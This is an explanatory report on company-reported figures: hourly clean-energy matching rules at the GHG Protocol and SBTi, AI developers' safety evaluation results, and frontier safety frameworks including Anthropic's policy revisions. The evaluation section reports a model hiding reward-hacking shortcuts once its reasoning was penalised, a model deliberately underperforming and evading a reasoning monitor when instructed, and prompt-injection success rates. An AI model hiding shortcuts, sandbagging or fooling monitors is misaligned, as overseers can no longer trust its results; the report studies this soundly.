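| Respondent | Ratings | Support | Neutral | Little or no support |
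|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 7% | 82% |
| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 7% | 82% |
| Consultants | 81 | 33% | 7% | 59% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 81 | 26% | 12% | 62% |
| Nonprofits and civil society | 71 | 49% | 6% | 45% |
| Academia and research | 31 | 48% | 6% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| Government institutions | 14 | 21% | 7% | 71% |
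| All respondents, including types not shown | 909 | 22% | 7% | 70% |

Companies and industry groups gave more than half of the ratings, which pulled the total down. But even without them, about 36% of the remaining respondents supported the rule and 56% did not. Nonprofits and academics, the groups with the least to gain or lose, split almost evenly. The data and software providers who liked the proposal so much would presumably sell the tools companies would need to comply with it.

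People respond to a consultation if they care enough or if someone encourages them to, so respondents aren't a representative sample. WattTime urged anyone worried about cost or the climate to "push back", and offered a tool that helped them draft comments. The number of responses therefore partly reflects how well each side organized.

Among opponents of hourly matching, 87% feared that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy at all, and 86% objected to the burden of data, administration and audits. Some described markets in Africa and Asia where utilities don't provide hourly data and registries can't issue hourly certificates. A rule that most companies in a country can't follow would not make their figures more accurate. Among supporters, 96% said hourly matching better reflects how the grid works, since it stops companies from claiming solar power after dark. Although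 71% of opponents doubted that hourly matching would make figures meaningfully more accurate, the solar example makes that doubt hard to accept for a large user that runs all night.

In July 2026, the board decided not to proceed with the single strict rule for now. It asked for further work on several market-based reporting approaches that reflect different ideas about how the method should help the climate, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Hourly matching may still be among them. If companies may choose one approach instead of having to report by all of them, readers will again be unable to compare companies' totals, as was the case before 2015.

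Sources disagree about when the finished standard will be published. The 2025 plan was to publish it at the end of 2027. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) still gives 2027, with a second consultation later in 2026. But on the same day, the Protocol announced that it would merge its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* puts the draft of the combined standard in the second quarter of 2027, and OneStop ESG expects publication in the last quarter of 2028. The later dates are probably right because they take the merger into account. The annual rule stays in force until the new standard is published.

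### A rule to disclose, not to comply

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) has already answered the same question. Its *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026) requires larger companies to report what share of their electricity they match hour by hour with low-carbon power. The rule applies in each grid region where a company uses at least 10 million kilowatt-hours a year, which the data center in the example would use in about four days. An outside party must check the figure, but companies report it only when SBTi assesses them at the end of a target cycle, not every year.

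A company can still meet its target by matching its electricity purchases to its consumption within twelve months, with no minimum hourly share. The purchases must meet a deliverability test and generally come from plants no more than 15 years old. Companies can earn optional public recognition with an hourly share of 50% until 2030, 75% until 2035 and 90% after that. The data center with only a solar contract would fall just short of the 50% level.

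SBTi's second public consultation had proposed a tougher rule, under which certain large users would match a growing share of their electricity by the hour. SBTi's *Understanding Scope 2 in the Updated Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) attributes the removal of this requirement to gaps in data, markets that were not ready and worries about long-term contracts. Staff were blunter when asked about the removal at a March 2026 meeting with SBTi's outside experts, answering that the basis was "the volume of opposed feedback", according to SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Expert Working Group (EWG) Meeting Minutes* (2026). They had also rejected a revised threshold because of how strongly companies opposed hourly matching. SBTi would review the evidence in detail only after publishing the standard.

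Some experts thought a gentler start was justified because the Greenhouse Gas Protocol was still far from a decision. Others called that position unjustifiable given the existing research. Several also criticized a compromise proposed by staff, under which only companies claiming 100% low-carbon electricity would have to match by the hour. They pointed out that a company could stay at 99% and keep matching by the year. NewClimate Institute (2026) calls the final result a missed opportunity, but thinks the recognition program sets a clear direction.

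### Capture or consultation

One reading is that companies captured the rule-makers. They funded the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and some of the research, and lobbied over the rule that determines their reported emissions. When experts proposed a rule that would raise many companies' figures, business respondents opposed it by about seven to one, and both organizations retreated.

On the other reading, the process worked. About 45 experts spent two years on the proposal and produced a stricter rule despite who was funding the work. Dike (2025) reported that the board then voted 10 to 1 to put it out for consultation. If the membership was the same, at least four of the board's five business members voted in favor. Companies that buy electricity in Kenya or Japan know things about those markets that a standard-setter needs to hear. Google, one of the Protocol's funders, supported the stricter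 rule.

The companies wanted different rules, which counts against the simplest version of capture, in which an industry writes the rule it wants. But opponents of a change can benefit from delay without agreeing on an alternative or winning the argument. Amazon, Meta and every other company can keep matching annually until a new standard takes effect.

The evidence of undue influence is stronger for SBTi than for the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. SBTi's staff said they acted on the amount of opposition and would examine the evidence afterwards. The Protocol's board has published the objections in detail and has not yet chosen a rule, so it could still adopt a strict one.

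Outsiders also have trouble telling which reading is right, because the Protocol's board votes by secret ballot and its members sign non-disclosure agreements. The board did not approve the minutes of its July 2025 meeting until July 2026. A complaint by two board members about a separate forest carbon dispute ended in April 2026 with a ruling they may not show anyone, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. One of those members wrote the account and also lists an appointment at Google.

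## Results of AI safety evaluations as company-reported figures

Companies that disagree about hourly matching still start from the same electricity meter readings, but AI developers have no comparable way to measure danger directly. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer gives it questions or tasks that stand in for parts of that work, scores the answers, and reports the result in the system card. Most of the choices the developer makes along the way can raise or lower that result without any change in the model.

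### From a risk to a percentage

A developer first decides which risks to test for. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company puts biological and chemical weapons in one category but focuses on biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm. Those tests would not reveal whether a model was unusually good at chemistry.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how the format of a test hid an improvement in OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI gave o3 the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems written by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. In the version OpenAI used, each question had one right answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version that required them to pick out every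 correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Both models had probably reached the ceiling of the easier version. SecureBio had not yet published its advice to use the harder version when OpenAI released o3, and OpenAI has since adopted that version.

Scores can also depend on the age of the tasks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web browser software. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model had seen old flaws in training, so it built a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on that set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an overview of the model. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since the first test gives partial credit and OpenAI describes the second in terms of complete exploits.

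A model changes during training, so the developer also has to choose which version to test. Many developers keep a "helpful-only" version that they have not trained to refuse dangerous requests, because refusing lowers a model's score just as not knowing the answer does. Outside testers often get an early version. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 on a version it had tested by 23 September. Anthropic released the finished model on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

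Prompts, tools and computing time also affect the score. A model that can search the web and run code will usually do better than one that can't, and many models do better when they reason for longer before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes running safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting and capability tests at the highest. Both choices probably make the model look less safe, since a model that reasons less is more likely to make mistakes and one that reasons more is more likely to solve a dangerous task. OpenAI still calls its capability results a lower bound, because someone with better prompts or more time might get the model to do more.

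Developers can test a model with its safeguards on or off. With them on, the model may look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of someone who got around them. OpenAI has a 60-question test of the practical know-how behind biological weapons, and it treats the experts' consensus score of 80% as the level of concern. Astra scored 63.33%, equivalent to 38 correct answers, but it had declined many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.00%, above the level of concern. OpenAI publishes both scores and relies on the higher one.

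A person or a program then has to grade the answers. One of Anthropic's tests asks whether a model can get dangerous DNA past DNA manufacturers' screening. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that its automatic grader may reject some valid designs and pass others that would not work. Human graders also disagree. Anthropic asked three chemistry experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median score is 3 and the mean is 2.

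Readers also need a comparison to interpret a score. In its spring 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

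Finally, the developer describes the result, usually by saying whether the model passed a threshold. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic could therefore report that the model exceeded the threshold on both tasks, but with a threshold of 0.85 the model would have exceeded it on only one. Such thresholds are often hard to justify. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that many thresholds for cyberattack risk are only weakly connected to empirical evidence.

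### How many attempts

The number of attempts can move a figure more than almost anything else. Suppose a model solves a task 5% of the time, and each try is independent of the others. It fails any one try with a probability of 0.95, and it fails ten in a row with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. It therefore solves the task at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time. In general, for a success rate of *p* and *n* tries:

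chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With fifty tries the chance is 92%. A developer could accurately report 5%, 40% or 92% for the same model and the same task.

The most informative figure depends on the type of misuse. A hacker who can tell immediately whether an attack worked, and who loses nothing when it fails, can keep trying, so the higher figures are a better measure of the danger. A novice with ten different answers to a laboratory problem may be unable to tell which is right, so the 5% figure may be more accurate in that case.

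Readers can't use the formula to convert an average over many tasks. On its first attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of analyzing software without its source code. The formula predicts 96% within four attempts, but noze gives 68.7%. The model evidently solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts help much less than they would if every task were equally hard. Readers therefore need the developer to publish both the one-attempt and four-attempt figures.

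The same arithmetic applies to figures for a model's resistance to attack. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something an AI model will read, such as a web page. According to developers' own figures, summarized in *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, a 7% success rate per attempt would produce that result, so a model described as blocking 93% of attacks could also be described as failing half the time. OpenAI reports Astra's resistance to such attacks as 99.79%, averaged over single queries, which readers can't compare with a ten-attempt figure.

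Developers also change their methods from one system card to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives examples from ordinary capability tests. Anthropic has switched between averaging five and ten trials on a science test, which affects how noisy the score is but not its expected value. On a mathematics test, OpenAI scored its o1 model by majority vote among 64 answers but used only eight for o3, a kind of change that can alter the expected score.

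### Two system cards on the same risk

OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards two days apart in September 2026, OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Both companies used SecureBio's virology test and a task from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, in which the model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus will still assemble a working protein shell, or capsid.

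| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology score | 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct | 58% |
| Virology level of concern | 31%, about the 80th percentile of experts | 22.1%, the experts' average |
| Capsid examples with known results | 5,000 | None |
| Capsid scoring | Rank correlation with measured results | How well the model separates working shells from failures |
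| Capsid level of concern | 0.600, based on expert advice | The score of ESM-2, an existing protein model |
| Capsid result | 0.528, below the level | Above the level |
| Could it help make known weapons? | Treats the model as if it could | Treats the model as if it could |
| Does it reach the higher level, for new weapons? | No | No |

The two companies chose different levels of concern for the virology test, although both took them from the same study of 36 virologists. The difference had no effect here because both models scored far above both levels.

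The companies' different passing standards may have affected the results on the capsid task. OpenAI reports that Astra fell short, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 passed. But Astra easily beat the 0.288 that OpenAI reports for ESM-2 on its version of the task, so it would have passed by Anthropic's standard. The reported results therefore don't by themselves show that Mythos 5.1 is more dangerous. Astra also had 5,000 examples to learn from, while Mythos 5.1 had only its existing training. Neither company treats the task as decisive, and Anthropic calls it "necessary but insufficient" as a sign of dangerous ability.

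Readers can't even tell which model is better at answering virology questions. Astra refused about 7% of them. Its score is 55.8% if refusals count as wrong, about 60% if they are left out, and 63.1% if they count as right. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, which is above the first figure but below the other two. SecureBio ran the test itself on an early version of Astra, left out the refusals, and got 57.8%.

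Small changes in the setup can also reorder models from the same company. Anthropic recently updated how it runs this test. Under the old setup, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while under the new one they scored 0.55 and 0.59. Anthropic is probably right that these differences aren't meaningful, but then a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between two companies' models also means little.

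Readers still can't work out several details from the cards. Anthropic writes in its summary that it ran all evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but later explains that several scores on the tests for known weapons come from an earlier helpful-only version. It doesn't specify which scores, so readers can't tell which version the 58% belongs to. It also doesn't say how many trials that score is based on. OpenAI doesn't explain how it combines the results of its four tests for known weapons into one verdict. Astra exceeded the level on three of them, or on two without the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests because their scores may have reached a ceiling.

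The most important conclusion in Anthropic's card, that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, is also the hardest to reconstruct. The model did well on the automated tests meant to bear on that question, but Anthropic relied mainly on the judgment of people who worked with the model and found it weak at new ideas and strategy. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, agrees with the conclusion but points out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. It also questions an automated test in which, by its estimate, human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

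### How completely developers report their tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies in drafting it. Its checklist covers much the same steps from test to figure as those described above, including, for example, the number of questions, who graded the answers and which version of the model was tested. The standard covers only the reporting, so a developer could meet it in full by thoroughly describing a poor test.

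Reed and colleagues, who helped write the standard, applied it to three system cards from spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one card, including 8 that were fully met, and no card met the other 7. Individual tests did worse than this combined result.

| System card | Best-reported test: criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
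| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the companies published a sample question or full details of how it prompted the model. They also didn't state what results would have changed their conclusions, so it is hard to tell whether any result would have counted against the developer.

These companies were already among the most open, and their cards came out before the standard. Three cards on one kind of risk are also a small sample. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and the Astra card supports this. For each of its four tests for known weapons, OpenAI gives the number of questions, the level of concern and the human score that level is based on.

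*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) looks more broadly at what companies disclose about their models. The 13 companies in the index averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. But IBM doesn't make the most capable models and probably has fewer dangerous details to withhold. Like the figures it examines, the index relies partly on company reporting, since seven of the companies prepared their own reports for it. Companies also earn points for disclosing results whether or not those results are good.

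### Where scores and danger diverge

A fully documented test may still measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared many models' scores on safety tests with a single measure of their general ability, and found that many of the safety scores rose with general ability. Scores on a test of ethical knowledge, for instance, mostly reflected how well models answered questions of any kind. A developer could therefore report progress on safety each time it released a more capable model, without having worked on safety. The models studied are now old, and not every test had this problem, but the same comparison is still a useful check on new tests.

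*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a clear case of a measure failing to track what it was meant to measure. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If that is a share of all shortcuts, then for every 1,000 before the change, the model discussed 888 and did not mention 112. Afterwards, it discussed about 346 and did not mention 198. The total therefore fell by 46%, less than the drop in discussed shortcuts, and the unmentioned ones, which are the hardest to catch, rose by more than three-quarters. Google published the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

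A model could also distort its own score. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would underperform deliberately without them. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model doing so. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this may be more common than the company believes.

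All of these tests are proxies for what people could do with a model's help, which an outcome study measures more directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

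One would have expected otherwise from the test scores of that period. On SecureBio's harder virology test, o3, released in April 2025, scored 44%, twice the expert virologists' average. Answering questions about a failed experiment evidently differs from helping a beginner carry one out. The scores probably overstated the danger in this case, whereas the favorable PUE and emissions figures in earlier sections made companies look better than they were.

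The trial doesn't settle the matter, because a study of 153 people can miss a modest effect and today's models are much more capable than those of mid-2025. Outcome studies are also slow. A developer can run a question set on every new version of a model, but may replace the model several times before researchers have trained novices, watched them work and analyzed the results. Developers therefore have good reason to use proxies, though readers can reasonably want an occasional trial that shows how far to trust those proxies.

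### The developers' case

Developers can point out that they publish unflattering results. OpenAI lists Astra's greater ability to evade monitoring among the most important facts about its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in a test of AI agents, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran that test without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so the refusal rate is probably lower than what users would encounter. OpenAI also corrected some of Astra's health scores after finding a mistake in its setup, and recorded the correction in a public change log.

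Developers have used much of the latitude described above against their own interest. In the one test where the choice changed the outcome, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which makes a model look more dangerous. Nothing in these cards shows that either company picked a method to get a better figure. There is some evidence of that in capability testing. McCaslin and colleagues cite research which found that companies sometimes tested several variants of a model to suit a particular benchmark. They warn that similar problems could arise with safety tests, but do not claim that they have.

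Developers also have sound reasons for leaving out some details. A published question about how to fix a failed step in growing a virus could help someone who is stuck on that step, and a full account of the prompts that drew the strongest performance from a model could serve as instructions for misusing it. If the questions became public, later models might also learn the answers in training, which would invalidate the test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show sensitive details to an independent body and publish its statement about them.

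These reasons do not cover everything the cards omit. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single sample question with the name of the pathogen blacked out, which would reveal little. They also think some companies may keep their prompting methods private because the methods are commercially valuable, which would protect the company rather than the public. It is hard to see how an attacker could use the number of trials behind a score or the name of the model version tested.

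## Safety frameworks in which AI companies set their own thresholds

A developer's response to a high score on a virology test depends on the capability thresholds in its frontier safety framework. These thresholds are the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The developer judges whether a model has reached a threshold, and it can rewrite the threshold before the next model comes out.

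### A model near a biology threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one of the more detailed frameworks. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that is much better than its predecessors at designing viruses.

The policy covers four risks: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and automated research that speeds up fields such as AI. Anthropic already treats its best models as able to help with known weapons, so it has to decide whether this model reaches the threshold for new weapons.

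A model reaches that threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic specifies that the weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and that the model's users are a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. With only the AI models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The new model must be able to guide them through the whole job, from designing the weapon to spreading it.

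However, the policy doesn't name a test or score that would settle the question, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide it. For example, the model might design viruses as well as a specialist but give poor advice on spreading them, and the experts who tried it might disagree about whether a good team could fill that gap. Someone at Anthropic would then have to make a judgment.

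Internal experts assess the risks and draft a report, which colleagues check for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, but these two bodies have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

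If Anthropic decides that the model has crossed the threshold, it plans to extend its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to a wider range of uses and to tell policymakers about the most worrying ways to misuse the model. A separate column of the policy describes a much more demanding standard that Anthropic thinks every developer should meet at this point. A developer should be able to argue strongly that neither using nor stealing the model would make even a well-funded group significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to meeting this standard alone.

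The policy does not require Anthropic to hold the model back. Its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the threshold for automated AI research, not by either weapons threshold. The same definition determines when Anthropic must get an outside review, although the trust can also ask for one. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

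Anthropic could also change the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version of its framework by the day it takes effect and record what changed, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.

### Words that leave the judgment to the company

Anthropic's lower biology threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use a known weapon. Suppose that in a trial, 2% of novices complete a crucial step without the model and 6% complete it with the model. The model triples their success rate, but 94% of those who use it still fail. A company could sincerely call that help significant or insignificant, because the policy doesn't give a number.

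Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out the wording that three leading companies use for cyberattacks.

| Framework | What crosses the threshold | What the company has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No cyber threshold | Everything |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How much help is sufficient and how much harm is severe |
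| OpenAI, High level (April 2025) | Automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | How well defended the targets must be and which flaws matter |
| OpenAI, Critical level (April 2025) | Building working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | How many systems are "many" and what counts as a new kind of attack |

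An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned cyberattacks but left the exact threshold for later. Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026, although it still tests for the ability to carry out such attacks.

AI companies set different thresholds for the same cyber capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached its Critical level for cyber capabilities. If Anthropic had found the same abilities in one of its models, it would have had no cyber threshold in its policy to apply. Google DeepMind would have had one, but Anterola and colleagues find nothing in its framework equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level.

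OpenAI's thresholds also depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the extra harm the model would cause. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks, their chance of success, and the damage per successful attack. Suppose that criminals now attempt 10,000 attacks a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $100 million. If a new model leads them to attempt 12,000 and 1.5% succeed, the total rises to $180 million, so the model adds $80 million of harm.

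If "severe" meant $50 million, a public release of this model would cross a threshold like Google DeepMind's. But if the company limited access to vetted users and this cut the extra harm by nine-tenths, to $8 million, the model would stay well below the threshold. Under OpenAI's approach, restricting access would not change whether the model had crossed the threshold, because the model would still have the same capabilities. Both approaches are reasonable, but two companies that report "below our cyber threshold" may mean different things.

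### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much these documents commit companies to do. The researchers, at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, took 65 criteria from practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance and weighted each one. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on every criterion, 780 judgments in all, and published a quotation and their reasoning for each judgment.

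Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A hypothetical company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54%, the study's "peer ceiling". For example, if one company scores 60% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 0% and 40%, they average 30% and 20%, but a company that matched the better score on each would average 50%.

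| Part of the framework | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which includes audits and who makes final decisions. Companies could copy these from older industries, yet seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The low ceiling for risk analysis is easier to excuse, since researchers are still working out how to do it. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most also attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important actions such as pausing development, so outsiders can't tell whether they have kept their commitments.

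Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, not what they did or how well they did it, so the median of 18% doesn't mean that companies take 18% of the precautions they should. A careful company would score badly if its document was short, and adding promises could raise a careless company's score. If customers or regulators began to reward the score, companies could game it like any other measure. The 54% is also only a rough guide to what is feasible, because it shows that at least one company was willing to commit to each practice, not that a single company could manage them all. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that it has since rewritten.

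### Thresholds that readers can't compare

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and each company could keep that promise by writing its own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues argue that, because outsiders often can't compare or check the resulting thresholds, a company can justify how fast and how widely it releases a model while claiming commitments similar to its competitors'. If one company adopts a weaker threshold, the others face pressure to match it. The table of cyber thresholds shows that the wording leaves room for this, but not that any company chose its wording for that reason.

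They propose a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, which would leave each company free to be stricter. They had mixed success working out that minimum. For cyberattacks, they built a model of expected harm but filled in many of its values with their own illustrative guesses. Even the current annual damage from cybercrime is uncertain, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. Automated AI research was the only area where they found a minimum that already covers what all three companies say.

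Thresholds for biology are hard to set, which partly excuses the companies. A threshold such as "raises a novice's chance of success by five percentage points" would be easier to check than "significantly help", but nobody could yet show that five was the right number. Companies could still agree on a provisional figure, or at least on a common way to measure the increase.

The natural place for AI companies to agree on common thresholds would be their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Stelling and colleagues cite a 2024 Forum publication as one of several studies describing what existing frameworks have in common. The typical outline includes thresholds, safeguards, governance, ways of identifying risks, and conditions for pausing. Companies have largely adopted this outline, but they fill it in differently. Two years after the Forum's publication, Anterola and colleagues found that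 thresholds still differed in scope, precision and even the risks they covered.

### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times and published a list of changes each time.

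| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or redefined | Anthropic's reason for loosening or redefining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin; a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided no longer triggers safeguards automatically | Frequent deadlines led to worse tests, and fixed methods go out of date |
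| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for help to state weapons programs; two levels for AI research | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Abilities don't fall into neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | Security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse is likelier through other routes |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; public safety goals | No promise to keep risk acceptable whatever competitors do | A pause by one company alone could make the world less safe |
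| 3.1, April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may pause in any circumstances | AI research threshold means doubled progress, not doubled productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Nothing | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Nothing | New definition of the novel-weapons threshold | To match the threat more closely |
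| 3.4, July 2026 | Duty to disclose that a public report has redactions | AI research threshold excludes steady progress; fewer staff see unredacted reports | The threshold was hard to define, and some information was too sensitive |

Some of the early changes followed directly from experience. In its public log, Anthropic (2026) admits several lapses in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out standard techniques, such as keeping the best of a model's several attempts, so they may have understated what the models could do. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed little risk. In response to the delay, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. That may be reasonable even though the delay was short, because the extra days had produced better tests, and a thorough test twice a year may well be more useful than a hurried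 one every quarter.

The timing of version 2.2 was more awkward, because it relaxed Anthropic's security standard just before the company had to meet it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats the standard covers. Its reasoning was plausible, since widespread dangerous misuse is more likely to come from someone tricking the model than from an employee stealing it.

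The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made the largest difference. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy a model that was far enough from the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 replaced this condition with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out, recommendations for the whole industry, and regular reports on the remaining risk. Readers now get more information about the risk but a weaker commitment from Anthropic.

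### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has changed its AI research threshold more than any of its other thresholds. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and redefined it in February, April and July 2026. It is also the one that Anthropic's models were approaching in 2026.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the two levels, which concerned the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it published the rewritten policy. The current policy has no entry-level threshold. Its threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI doubles, plausibly because of automated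 research. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

However, Anthropic didn't use the difficulty to avoid work. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the lower threshold. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to examine how the model might act against its developers' wishes and explain how it had reduced that risk.

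The current definition of doubled progress is strict because progress must be double the faster of two baselines. Suppose that, on some scale of ability, models improved by at most 10 points a year before AI contributed much to the research. They would now improve by 6 points a year without AI's help, but they improve by 14 with it. AI has more than doubled the current pace, but the threshold would be 20 points a year, double the earlier pace. Anthropic set the rule this way because it wants to detect progress that keeps accelerating, and steady progress may not speed up.

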